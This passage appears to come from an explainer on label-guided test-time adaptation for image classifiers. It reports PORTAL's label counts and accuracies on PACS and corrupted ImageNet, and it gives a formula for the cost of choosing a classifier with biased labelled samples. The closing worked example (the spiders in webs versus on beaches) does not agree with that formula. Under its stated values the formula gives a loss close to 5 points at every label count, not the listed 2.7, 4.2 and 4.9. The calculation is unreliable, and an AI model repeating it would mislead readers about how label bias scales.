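| Corrupted ImageNet | +1.41 points | +0.59 points |

On PACS, using a few labels to choose which batches to adapt on turned a harmful adaptation into a useful one. The gain was 1.79 points with the labelled images excluded from the score. On corrupted ImageNet, choosing batches this way lost more than half of the gain from always adapting. At about three per batch, the labels also add up to roughly 2,400 over the 816 batches of the PACS stream.

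PORTAL needs far fewer labels when the choice is clear. On corrupted pictures in ten classes, it used about 612 labels, while a simpler rule with similar accuracy needed 7,065. But always applying the best fixed adaptation used no labels and was slightly more accurate, at 79.65% compared with PORTAL's 79.26%. The labels can be more useful as training data. When Zhang and colleagues also used them to train new candidates for later batches, accuracy on PACS rose from 59.68% to 72.64%.

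All of this assumes that the labelled images resemble the ones the model has to classify. Suppose one candidate is better than another by $\Delta$ in use, but the way people choose images to label shifts the measured difference by $b$. With $m$ labels and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each comparison, Zhang and colleagues approximate the expected loss from choosing the wrong candidate as

$$\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\Delta+b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

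where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a classifier that follows the animal is 5 points better in use, but people label mostly animals in their usual surroundings, a classifier that follows the background might look 5 points better instead. With $\sigma=0.5$, the expected loss is then 2.7 points after one label, 4.2 after 100 and 4.9 after 400. A large set of labelled spiders in webs can therefore be worse than no labels at all for choosing a classifier that will meet spiders on beaches.
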